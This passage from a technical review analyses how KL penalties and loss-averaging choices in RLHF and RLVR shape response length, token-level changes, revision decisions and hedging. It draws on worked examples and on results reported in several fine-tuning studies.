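The length-only reward gives a clearer comparison because one of its runs had no penalty. The penalty shortened responses by 49 tokens on WebGPT and 65 on RLCD, which is more than it would shorten those of an optimal policy. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 1/156, or 0.16β, for each token up to the target of 156. That is far too steep for the penalty to keep an optimal policy well below the target, but the trained policy stopped at 118 tokens. Drift would explain the difference, since unnecessary changes add KL at every token and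 writing less reduces the total, but slower learning would explain it too.

The penalty also affected what the model added to make its responses longer. On RLCD, the judges preferred the length-trained model to the initial model 64% of the time with the penalty and 51% without it, even though the responses were much longer without it. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty led the model to add description rather than repetition, because repetitive text has a high KL.

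Another of their baselines used no reinforcement learning. It sampled eight responses from the initial model and kept the longest, which raised the mean length from 100 to 141 tokens on WebGPT and from 59 to 117 on RLCD. Choosing one response out of eight can't make any response more than eight times as probable, so the KL from the initial model is at most log 8, or 2.1 nats. At β = 0.04, the KL penalty for nearly doubling the RLCD length this way would be at most about 0.08.

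Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward model was the main source of the length increase. Among responses to the same prompt, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference data was less skewed towards length, with the longer response winning 56%, 60% and 63% of comparisons respectively. They found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer response.

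Changing the reward could even make responses shorter. After the Stack comparisons were balanced by length and the reward model was retrained, PPO produced responses of 148 tokens, down from an initial 203, and the judges preferred them to responses from the standard run 57% of the time. Balancing wasn't reliable, however, since it left most of the correlation between reward and length in place on the RLCD data. A reward model for harmlessness, whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3, also didn't lead to longer responses.

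### Length growth under GRPO

More recent evidence also suggests that a small KL penalty doesn't prevent length growth. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 chat models using GRPO and a reward model, with β = 0.001. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, mean response length grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 1,139 to 2,374 for the 4-billion-parameter model.

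A KL penalty this small could hardly have stopped responses from getting longer. If a model is equally likely to stop at every token, doubling its mean response length adds about 0.3 nats of KL per response, whatever the starting length. At β = 0.001, that is a penalty of 0.0003, while the rewards in these runs ranged from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues then kept β the same and added their own method, which multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + αL/L̄), where L is the response's length, L̄ is the average length of the group of responses to the same prompt, and α = 0.00133. A response of twice the average length therefore received at most 0.0013 less reward than one of average length. Yet the larger model's responses stayed at 1,178 tokens, and its benchmark score was 92.8, compared with 90.6 for ordinary GRPO. Such a small incentive can work because GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which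 doesn't apply to the KL term, magnifies it when the responses have similar rewards.

Their mathematics runs had no KL penalty, and responses became shorter on some tests and longer on others. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, GRPO reduced the mean length from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens on the 2024 AIME and from 14,032 to 12,540 on the 2025 AIME. On two easier tests it increased the mean length, from 6,385 to 7,256 tokens on AMC 2023 and from 3,994 to 5,006 on MATH500. The 1.5-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. Removing the penalty therefore need not make responses longer, but these runs don't isolate its effect, because the chat and mathematics experiments also differed in their models, rewards and length limits.

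Without a penalty, all correct answers earn the same reward, so the objective doesn't determine their length. Fatemi and colleagues found that correct MATH500 answers from the same 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,204 tokens. Li and colleagues' GRPO run therefore moved away from the length that a small penalty would favour at the optimum.

Fatemi and colleagues also report a case in which the penalty seems to have made some responses much shorter. They ran GRPO on problems that the model never solved, so all rewards were equal, and they say the KL term made the minimum response length collapse. The penalised objective can't explain this, because when all rewards are equal, its optimum is the reference model, which would leave lengths unchanged. The collapse must therefore come from how training estimated or applied the penalty.

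### Averaging the loss over tokens

How an algorithm averages its loss can also change response length, with or without a KL penalty. Fatemi and colleagues analysed PPO when the only reward, r, arrives at the last token and the code averages the loss over the response's T tokens. With generalised advantage estimation and a decay factor of 0.95, a token n steps before the end receives 0.95ⁿ times the final prediction error, which is r minus the predicted value. These weights add up to about 20 for a long response, so the average loss is about −20/T times the final error, plus a bounded term from earlier prediction errors.

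If the error is −1, a 100-token response has a loss of about 0.2 and a 1,000-token response has one of about 0.02. If the error is +1, the shorter response has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long responses when the model fails and short ones when it succeeds. To test this, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a constant reward of −0.5 on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Responses grew longer as the loss fell.

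The loss is calculated on responses that the model has already written, so an update can only change the probabilities of tokens, not reduce the loss by lengthening the responses. Averaging gives each token in a 1,000-token response a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. Training therefore discourages short failures and reinforces short successes more strongly than long ones, which leads to the same conclusion. The analysis also assumes that the final error has the same sign as the reward. If the value predictor learned to predict −0.5 on these problems, both the error and the effect would disappear.

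Setting the decay factor to 1 removes the dilution, but Fatemi and colleagues show that the noise from prediction errors then grows in proportion to length.

The original version of GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argued that dividing by length encourages long wrong answers, and proposed removing the division. Fatemi and colleagues object that the sum being divided also grows with length, so the average loss need not depend on length. This is true of the loss, but the strength of the update at a given token does depend on length. Fatemi and colleagues themselves prove that when one of two correct answers is shorter, its first token usually gets the stronger update because of the same division. The two accounts therefore agree on the direction of the bias.

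One can also divide the summed loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch, so that each token has equal weight. A 1,000-token response then has ten times as much influence on the update as a 100-token response. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Limite 1B*, a report on a mathematics model with one billion parameters. They say that both methods introduce length-related biases and that they prefer this one.

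### Dividing the penalty by length

Averaging the loss over a response usually divides the KL term by its length too, and some objectives do this explicitly. In the idealised case, the policy maximises the average of

R − (β/L) · log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

and training follows the exact gradient. As with the ordinary penalty, moving probability between responses can't help at the optimum, so R − (β/L) · log(π/π_ref) − β/L must equal one constant, λ, for every response. This gives

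log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] = L(R − λ)/β − 1

where λ is whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. Under the ordinary penalty, the log-ratio depends only on the reward. Here, the distance between the reward and λ is multiplied by the length, as if each response had its own coefficient, β/L. The penalty therefore restrains long responses less, in both directions. With rewards of 0 and 1, it lets the policy raise the probability of long correct answers far more than that of short ones, and reduce the probability of long wrong answers far more too.

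Dividing the penalty by length also changes the optimal policy when every response has the same reward. Under the ordinary penalty, the optimal policy in this case is the reference model. Under the averaged penalty, with the reference model that stops with probability 0.01, solving for λ gives an optimal mean length of 270 tokens instead of 100, at every β. The policy gains by moving probability from short responses to long ones, because the negative log-ratios of the short responses are divided by small numbers and the positive log-ratios of the long ones by large numbers. The averaged penalty can therefore be negative overall, which a KL divergence never is. The gain is only about 0.014β, so real training might never find this optimum.

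If the reward also increases steadily with length, the exponent contains L², and no optimum exists no matter how small the reward per token is. Under the ordinary penalty, length grows without limit only when the reward per token is above a threshold.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) argues the opposite, that averaging the penalty removes a bias. It argues that a summed penalty grows with length and can favour short outputs, while the strength of an averaged penalty doesn't depend on length. The paper trains small models to answer questions in several languages using English documents, and it penalises departures from a stronger teacher model rather than from the small model's own starting point.

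This argument is correct for a policy with steady drift. At k nats per token, the summed penalty over L tokens is βkL, and the averaged penalty is βk at any length. Steady drift is a reasonable assumption here because the small model differs from its teacher almost everywhere from the start. The argument fails for a policy that can concentrate its KL in particular tokens or responses, because such a policy can exploit the lower penalty per nat in long responses.

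Neither effect is likely to have been strong in the paper's experiments. The experiments differentiated the penalty in the loss and left out the part of the gradient through which a penalty changes how often the model writes long responses. Averaging over tokens mainly determined how strongly the penalty pulled the model toward the teacher at each token. This pull was ten times as strong for a token in a 20-token answer as for one in a 200-token answer. The reward also included a separate length penalty to discourage runaway outputs.

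Dividing the summed penalty by a fixed number, such as the average response length before training, makes β easier to compare between tasks. This only rescales β, so the optimum is still a tilted distribution with no built-in preference for length.

### Length-normalised DPO

The same choice arises in DPO, whose standard version sums the log-ratio over tokens to get its implicit reward. Summing doesn't keep responses short. When Singhal and colleagues applied DPO to their three datasets, mean lengths rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

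Prignano and colleagues used the average log-ratio per token instead of the sum, with β = 5. They argue that summing makes the gap between two implicit rewards depend partly on length. Suppose a preferred response has 1,000 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01 nats. The summed log-ratios are 10 and 1, so DPO treats the preference as largely learned. The averages are both 0.01, so the gap is zero and the normalised loss is the same as before training.

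Averaging can also let the policy move much further from the reference model on long text when fitting the same preferences, because a 1,000-token response needs ten times the total log-ratio of a 100-token response to reach the same average. Malladi informally justifies averaging based on the labels rather than the penalty. If another language model labels the data, and its hidden reward is roughly response length times quality per token, then dividing by length recovers the quality per token. Malladi is more cautious about doing this for human preferences, since people may have good reasons for wanting a longer answer.

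## How does the penalty affect early and decisive tokens?

The KL penalty weights each nat of divergence equally at every token, so it doesn't inherently favour changing early tokens or late ones. The optimal policy departs from the reference model wherever the choice of token changes the soft value, which is the highest achievable value of future reward minus future KL penalties. Early tokens often change it because much of the response depends on them, but a decisive token can come anywhere. Training code that leaves out the penalties on later tokens has a different optimum and can change early choices much more than the penalised objective would.

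### Where the optimal policy departs from the reference model

At the optimum, a token's log-ratio is the change in soft value that it causes, divided by β. In RLVR this has a simple form. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and let p be the reference model's chance of finishing correctly from a given prefix. The soft value of that prefix is β log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)). At β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000, so unless p is tiny, the soft value is close to 1 + β log p. Subtracting the value before a token from the value after it gives

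log [ π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] ≈ log [ p(after) / p(before) ]

A token that raises the chance of success from 10% to 90% has a log-ratio of log 9, or 2.2 nats, wherever it appears in the response.

The optimal policy can also change only a limited number of tokens substantially. As β approaches zero, its total KL on a prompt rises towards log(1/p), where p is now the chance of success from the prompt. For a problem that the reference model solves 8% of the time, this limit is 2.5 nats. The total is the average, over responses, of the summed KLs at each prefix, so responses can have at most 25 prefixes on average with a KL of 0.1 nats or more, even if they run to thousands of tokens.

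### Keeping a good continuation reachable

When β is large, we can approximate the soft value by expanding the exponential and the logarithm in its formula and keeping the first two terms:

V ≈ E[R] + Var(R) / (2β)

The mean and variance are those of the reward when the reference model writes the rest of the response. Because of the variance term, an uncertain reward of 0 or 2 had a higher soft value than a certain reward of 1 in the earlier example.

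A lower bound holds at every β. If the reference model would continue from a prefix to some ending with probability q, and that ending earns R, then

V ≥ R − β log(1/q)

The right side is the reward of that ending minus the penalty for always choosing it. A risky opening can therefore be worth choosing even if it usually fails, as long as the penalty for steering it to a good ending is small enough.

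Suppose a response starts with either token A or token B, and the reference model picks each half the time. A always leads to a reward of 1. B leads to a reward of 2 with a reference probability of 0.1, and otherwise to 0, so its average reward is only 0.2. At β = 0.5, the soft value after B is

0.5 · log(0.1 · e⁴ + 0.9) = 0.925

The soft value is 1 after A and 0.925 after B. The log-odds of B against A are therefore (0.925 − 1)/0.5, or −0.15, so the optimal policy picks B about 46% of the time. After B, it raises the probability of the good continuation from 10% to 86%.

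The two models in this example are almost identical at the first token, where the KL is 0.003 nats. Almost all of the change happens later, and the KL is 1.58 nats at the choice that follows B.

The next table shows how the optimum depends on β. The last column is for a token-level loss.

| β | Soft value after B | Optimal probability of B | Probability of B with a token-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
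| 10 | 0.219 | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.494 | 38% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.925 | 46% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 1.770 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The variance approximation gives 0.218 at β = 10, which is almost exact, but 0.56 at β = 0.5, which is much too low.

As β falls, the optimal probability of B first drops and then rises. At β = 1, the difference in reward already affects the optimal policy, but the KL penalty for steering B towards its good ending is still too large. The two openings are equally good at β = 1/log 9 (about 0.455), and below that the optimal policy prefers B. Weakening the penalty can therefore change whether training makes an opening more or less likely.

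### Leaving out the charges on later tokens

A KL loss computed separately at each token ignores how that token affects later charges. To find where such training settles, let Q(s, a) be the expected task reward after token a, with the current policy writing the rest. Moving probability towards a at prefix s then improves the training signal at the rate

Q(s, a) − β log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] − β

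Training stops changing the policy when this rate is the same for every token at the prefix, which gives

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) / β )

This is a fixed point, because Q depends on the policy that the formula defines. We can solve it by starting with the last choice and working backwards. The derivation assumes that the loss has the correct gradient for each token's own KL, as K2 does, and that training can adjust the policy at each prefix separately.

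In the example, no further penalties follow the choice after B, so the policy picks the good continuation 86% of the time, as the optimal policy does. The expected reward after B is then 2 × 0.858, or 1.72, compared with 1 after A. At β = 0.5, this makes B about 4.2 times as likely as A, so the policy picks B 81% of the time, while the optimal policy picks it 46% of the time. The KL penalty after B is 0.5 × 1.58, or 0.79, and because the policy ignores it when choosing between A and B, the odds of B are e^1.58, or 4.9, times higher.

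The policy from the token-level loss gets an average task reward of 1.58, compared with 1.33 for the optimal policy, so it would look better on a test that measured only task reward. But its KL is twice as high (1.48 nats against 0.74), and its penalised score is lower (0.84 against 0.96). Ignoring later KL penalties, as the token-level loss does, is also not equivalent to lowering β. With the full penalty and β lowered to 0.35, the optimal policy would get more reward (1.60) at a lower KL (1.39 nats) than the policy from the token-level loss.

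The distinction between immediate and later penalties predates RLHF. In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) compared the KL penalty to a penalty for "mental effort" and noted that a common gradient formula counts only the effort an action requires immediately, not the effort it leads to later. They tested both versions on Atari video games, with a uniform distribution as the reference. Including later penalties gave the same or possibly better scores, even though they had tuned the training settings for the version that omits them. With a uniform reference, the penalty mainly encourages varied actions, so these results are weak evidence of how much the omission matters when the reference is a trained language model.

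### Which tokens training changes

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, provides the most detailed measurements of where reinforcement learning changes a language model. It compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on automatically checked answers. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability per update. The other was trained with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained GRPO recipe.

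Meng and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each 2024 AIME problem from each trained model and compared the model's next-token distribution with the base model's at every position. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions that ranges from 0 to log 2. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL.

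The main measurements could have exaggerated this sparsity. They included only the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of each distribution, so the divergence was exactly zero whenever both models gave the same token at least 70% probability, even if their full distributions differed. However, Meng and colleagues found similar patterns with estimates of the full distributions, and with other models and test questions.

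On average, the divergence was highest near the start of the response, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. The study links the early peak to choices about the overall approach, and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. Individual responses varied widely, and large divergences were scattered throughout.

Training mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At positions with a large divergence, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Even under DAPO, only about 5% of these most probable tokens had a base probability below 0.01.

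### Swapping tokens between the two models

To test whether these few changes produced the gains in accuracy, Meng and colleagues combined the two models during generation. In one setup, the base model wrote the response, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two distributions differed by more than a threshold. In the other, the roles were reversed. The researchers also limited the number of these interventions, after which the model writing the response finished alone. The table gives the results on the 2024 AIME, counting only interventions that led to a different token.

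| Main model | Tokens taken from | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On the 2025 AIME, 13 tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own 12.7%.

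This result follows partly from the design. If one model's tokens replace the other's wherever the two differ noticeably, the mixture must behave much like the model that supplies them. The paper proves this for a KL threshold, showing that the KL between the mixture and the supplying model is at most the threshold times the average number of positions where no token is replaced. The design didn't guarantee that so few replacements would be enough, or determine how the gains would build up. Accuracy rose steadily as the limit on replacements increased. The first few had a measurable effect, but recovering the full gain took replacements throughout the response.

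The base model's substitute tokens usually looked reasonable to a human reader, but using enough of them removed the whole benefit of training. A token can therefore change the chance of success without being an obvious mistake. The experiment can identify such tokens only after training, because it needs the trained model to find them.

### Why change concentrates near the start

The KL penalty alone can't explain these patterns, because DAPO produced both the sparse changes and the early peak without the penalty. Meng and colleagues also found an early peak after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset of reasoning answers, and the changes were larger and affected more positions throughout the response than under DAPO.

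The difference between DAPO and SimpleRL doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either, since the two methods also differ in other ways. In a more controlled comparison, the researchers trained two DAPO models that differed only in how much one update could increase a token's probability. Training with the tighter limit changed fewer positions but produced a higher average divergence at the start. The researchers didn't run a similar comparison with and without a KL penalty.

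A simpler explanation is that once a response has begun in a certain way, the base model can often already continue it, so training has little left to change. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reported in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. After the opening words of a refusal, the base model already assigns high probability to the rest, so the gradients of supervised fine-tuning and DPO are small on later tokens and most of the learning happens at the start. Supervised fine-tuning shows this pattern even though it includes no penalty for departing from a reference model.

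If this explanation is right, changing where a model makes its decision should change where fine-tuning alters its predictions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before writing a token that records its decision. The model's divergence from one without the safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. The soft value predicts the same pattern for a reward that depends on the decision, because tokens after the decision have little effect on that reward.

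A fine-tuned model can also differ from its base model throughout the response. *SAVeR²* (2026), which used verifiable rewards to train reasoning models for safety, measured the average KL to the base model at each token position. The KL stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and was very low on general prompts. The optimal policy under a KL penalty could show this pattern if the reward depended on many steps of the reasoning, but the KL could also be high because training changed tokens that had no effect on the reward. The low KL on general prompts rules out a large shift across all prompts, but training may still have made unnecessary changes on safety prompts.

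### Critical tokens and a weighted penalty

A critical token is one whose choice largely decides whether the rest of the response succeeds. If the reference model usually gets such a token wrong, the policy has to depart from it there, which the penalty discourages. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with a small GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters.

Vassoyan and colleagues first trained the model from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step. They then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model tended to fail at particular steps, where it treated the longer number as if it had a familiar length. When it got a token wrong at one of these steps, it never recovered. It was also much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere,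 so they included uncertainty in their definition of a critical token.

Their remedy multiplies the penalty at each prefix s by a measure of the reference model's certainty:

w(s) = [ (H_max − H(s)) / H_max ]^k

H(s) is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, H_max is the maximum entropy, and k sets how quickly the penalty falls as uncertainty grows. The weight is 1 when the reference model is certain of the next token and 0 when it considers all tokens equally likely. With a vocabulary of 20 characters, for example, a reference model split evenly between two of them has a certainty of 0.77. At k = 10, the penalty is then 7% of its usual strength.

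For the main comparison, Vassoyan and colleagues took a model that had learned to add numbers of up to seven digits and trained it on eight-digit numbers. It learned considerably better with the weighted penalty than with the ordinary one. At the two critical tokens they tracked, the probability of the right choice rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, while under the ordinary penalty it repeatedly fell back to about where it had started. The advantage held over a wide range of k.

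The optimum alone doesn't explain these reversals. A token that decides the reward has a large effect on the soft value, so the optimal policy would change it unless β were high. One possible cause is that the model receives no reward until it gets several critical tokens right. While it still gets the later ones wrong, getting an earlier one right raises the expected reward only slightly, and the penalty can cancel that gain. The weighting also reduces the total penalty, which may account for some of the improvement, especially at large k.

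Lowering β for one token also affects the tokens before it. In the two-branch example, suppose β stays at 0.5 for the first token but drops to 0.1 for the choice after B. The soft value after B rises from 0.925 to 1.77 because the policy incurs a smaller penalty for favoring the good continuation. This raises the optimal probability of B from 46% to 82%.

When the penalty coefficient varies between tokens, the optimum is also no longer the tilted distribution over whole responses. Two responses with equal reward can have a different probability ratio than in the reference model, because their tokens have different coefficients. *Se-DPO* (2026), which uses a separate coefficient for each token in DPO, notes a related complication, which is that the normalising constants at each position generally don't cancel between the preferred and rejected responses because the two have different prefixes.

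### Is uncertainty a good guide?

A weight based on certainty works only if the tokens that need to change are ones where the reference model is unsure. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) suggests that they are in mathematical reasoning. It attributes nearly all the gains from RLVR to a minority of high-entropy tokens, which determine the line of reasoning that follows. The entropy of the other tokens changed little during training.

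Later methods vary the KL constraint by token entropy, but for different reasons. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) sets separate KL and update limits for high- and low-entropy tokens, on the view that low-entropy tokens mostly carry facts or complete words and should stay close to their original probabilities. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) constrains low-entropy tokens to prevent the policy from becoming too certain to keep exploring, with stronger constraints on tokens whose updates are more likely to reduce entropy further.

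In the DAPO measurements, positions where the base model was confident mostly stayed unchanged, but it had also been confident at many of the positions that changed substantially. Weighting the penalty by certainty would apply almost all of it at those positions, even if the reference model was confidently wrong. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address overconfidence. Under SimpleRL, substantial changes were concentrated at positions where the base model was uncertain, so the rule would have suited that model better.

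Meng and colleagues also tested whether training should concentrate on tokens that are already changing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO and weighted each token's reward signal by how much its distribution had changed in recent updates. Average accuracy on three sets of problems rose from 42.5% to 45.1% when the tokens that had changed most got more weight, and to 44.9% when those that had changed least did. Since opposite rules helped about equally, the experiment doesn't show which tokens should be allowed to change more.

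### Decisions to stop or revise

After writing an answer, a reasoning model has to decide whether to accept it or try again. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the KL penalty restrains this decision far less than it restrains the solution. If so, the penalty would favour learning when to revise over learning to solve problems better.

Zhao and colleagues divide a response into attempts and decisions. An attempt of L tokens contributes L log-ratios to the penalty, while the decision after it contributes one. If every log-ratio is about δ, the penalty is about Lδ for the attempt and δ for the decision. The reward gives both the same signal because it depends on the whole response. They conclude that the decision can improve with little resistance from the penalty, while the attempt stays close to the reference model.

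The conclusion depends on every token having the same δ, which isn't true at the optimum. There, the log-ratios over an attempt add up to its total change in soft value divided by β, regardless of how many tokens it has. The same rule applies to the decision.

A single decision can have a larger log-ratio than a whole attempt. Suppose the reference model's first attempt at a problem takes 300 tokens and is correct half the time. Whether the answer is right or wrong, the model then stops 90% of the time and otherwise makes one more attempt, which is also correct half the time. Its chance of finishing with a correct answer is therefore 50% at the prompt, 95% after a correct first attempt and 5% after a wrong one.

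With a small β, the log-ratios over a correct first attempt add up to log(0.95/0.5), or 0.64 nats, an average of about 0.002 per token. After a wrong attempt, trying again raises the chance of success from 5% to 50%, so the decision to try again has a log-ratio of log 10, or 2.3 nats. The 0.64 and 2.3 nats would be the same if the attempt took 3,000 tokens. The penalty on the decision is more than three times the penalty on the entire attempt, but the decision is valuable enough that the optimal policy almost always tries again after a wrong answer.

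Most of the distributions measured on Qwen2.5-32B barely changed, so the equal-size assumption doesn't fit that model. The assumption fits a policy that drifts steadily, as in the discussion of response length.

The penalty's effect also depends on where the code applies it. Zhao and colleagues analyse KL in the reward, where they say GRPO places it. The original GRPO instead applies it as a token-level loss, so the penalty on each token doesn't grow with the length of the attempt.

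Their experiments support the claim that reinforcement learning improves decisions, but don't test the role of the penalty. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning on examples that included corrections. Both learned to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit ones, and the researchers then tested them on multiplying three-digit numbers by numbers of various lengths. When the second number had six digits, the reinforcement-learning model got 90% right and the supervised model got 49%. When it had nine digits, the scores were 34% and 0%.

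To separate the two skills, Zhao and colleagues estimated how often a first attempt was correct, how often the model accepted a correct answer and how often it rejected a wrong one. On the hardest problems, the reinforcement-learning model still rejected about 40–60% of its wrong answers, while the supervised model's rate fell towards zero. Under their formula for overall accuracy, if attempts succeed 20% of the time and the model accepts every correct answer, rejecting half of the wrong ones raises its final accuracy from 20% to 33%.

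The comparison changes the whole training method and doesn't vary the KL penalty. Even if the penalty contributed nothing, the better decisions could come from learning on the model's own mistakes or from a reward that depends on the final answer. Training the same model at several values of β, including zero, and measuring these three rates each time would test the proposed mechanism directly.

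## Does the penalty make a model hedge?

The KL penalty does not inherently push a model towards hedging. "Hedging" can mean cautious wording, such as "probably" or "I am not sure", or it can mean spreading probability over several answers. The penalty pulls the policy's rate of cautious wording towards the reference model's, whether that rate is high or low. It also keeps every answer the reference model could give possible, but at the small values of β in common use, some of those answers can be too rare to ever appear.

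A model can hedge in one sense and not the other. If it always writes "It is probably Paris", its wording is cautious but its answers don't vary. Its answers can also vary while its wording stays confident, as when it writes "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" the other half, without qualification. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals of confidence: the probabilities a model gives its tokens, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model's token probabilities can match its accuracy while its stated confidence doesn't, or the reverse.

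### Cautious wording at the optimum

Suppose the reference model hedges in 30% of its answers to a question, and an assertive answer gets 0.2 more reward than a hedged one. The tilted distribution divides the reference model's odds of hedging, 0.3/0.7, by exp(0.2/β). The table gives the optimal rate of hedging for this reward and for one that favours hedging by the same amount.

| β | Reward favours assertion by 0.2 | Reward favours hedging by 0.2 |
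|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 76% |
| 0.02 | 0.002% | 99.99% |
| no penalty | 0% | 100% |

At every β, the optimal hedging rate lies between the reference model's 30% and the rate that the reward alone would produce. A stronger penalty therefore increases hedging if the reward favours assertion and reduces it if the reward favours hedging.

A reward for correct answers can produce this gap. Suppose 20% of a model's guesses are right, and the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. If a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing earns 0.2 more on average than saying "I don't know". At β = 0.1, the best policy for this model says "I don't know" 5.5% of the time, down from 30% before fine-tuning. If a wrong answer instead earns −0.5, guessing earns −0.2 on average, and the best policy says "I don't know"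 76% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks score answers in the first way and so reward guessing.

So far, all hedged answers have had the same average reward, and the policy couldn't pick out the better assertions. Now suppose hedged answers always score 0.5, while half of the possible assertive answers score 1 and half score 0. The averages are equal, but at β = 0.5 the optimal rate of hedging falls from 30% to 22% if the policy can learn which assertions score well, and stays at 30% if it can't. This objective therefore gives hedged answers no advantage for being the safer choice.

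### Rewards that favour confidence, and rewards that favour caution

Early evidence suggested that reward models favour confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of each response and a low score (0 to 3) to another. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even for responses that the dataset labelled as the worse of a pair. Models trained with PPO or DPO also stated higher confidence on a common-sense test than their counterparts without that training.

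Leng and colleagues reduced overconfidence by retraining the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones, then using it in PPO. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B had an ECE 6.44 points lower than with standard PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. A control run with the same prompts asking for confidence but the original reward model was less well calibrated. This suggests the reward model was a cause of the overconfidence.

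AI judges can have the opposite preference. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) edited 96 responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They changed phrases such as "there is X" to "there appears to be X" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image", without changing the claims. Three AI judges gave the edited responses average scores 0.17 to 0.20 higher than the originals and flagged slightly fewer of them as containing invented details. Every edit combined the two changes, so the scores don't show how much the hedging contributed.

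Liang and colleagues also found that, in preference pairs labelled by AI judges, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many hedging expressions as before, and 4.1 times as many instances of "seems to be". If the trained model also wrote longer responses, length would account for part of the increase. The comparisons varied only the labels and kept training settings such as β fixed, so they don't show what β contributed.

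### Does a higher β make summaries neutral?

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that the penalty itself makes text cautious, in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then scored the sentiment of each summary with a classifier. Low variance in these scores means that the summaries have become more alike in tone, and the researchers interpret this as a shift towards neutrality.

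| Training | β | Variance in sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 |

Krasitskii and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is the main cause of the neutral tone. But the reference model is the supervised model, which has a variance of 0.210. A higher β should keep the policy closer to that model, yet in these runs the variance moved further from 0.210 as β rose. This could still happen at the optimum, where the total KL falls as β rises but a single feature can move the other way over some range, as the probability of the risky opening did in the previous section. The study doesn't report the KL for each run, so it is unclear whether a higher β restrained the policy at all.

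The trend may come from how the code applied the penalty. The paper's gradient formula differentiates the log-ratio directly, which is K1 in the loss. If the code did the same, raising β would have added noise without restraining the policy. But this can't explain the DPO runs, which show the same trend and have no such term.

The paper also reports that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the "negative attribution" on emotional words. That figure is the negative share of the KL penalty's own effect. The same share is 75% for PPO's limit on update size and 58% for the reward model. These shares don't show how much of the total suppression each component caused. The attribution formula also has a problem, because the derivative of the log-ratio with respect to a token's log-probability is 1 for every token and so can't single out emotional words.

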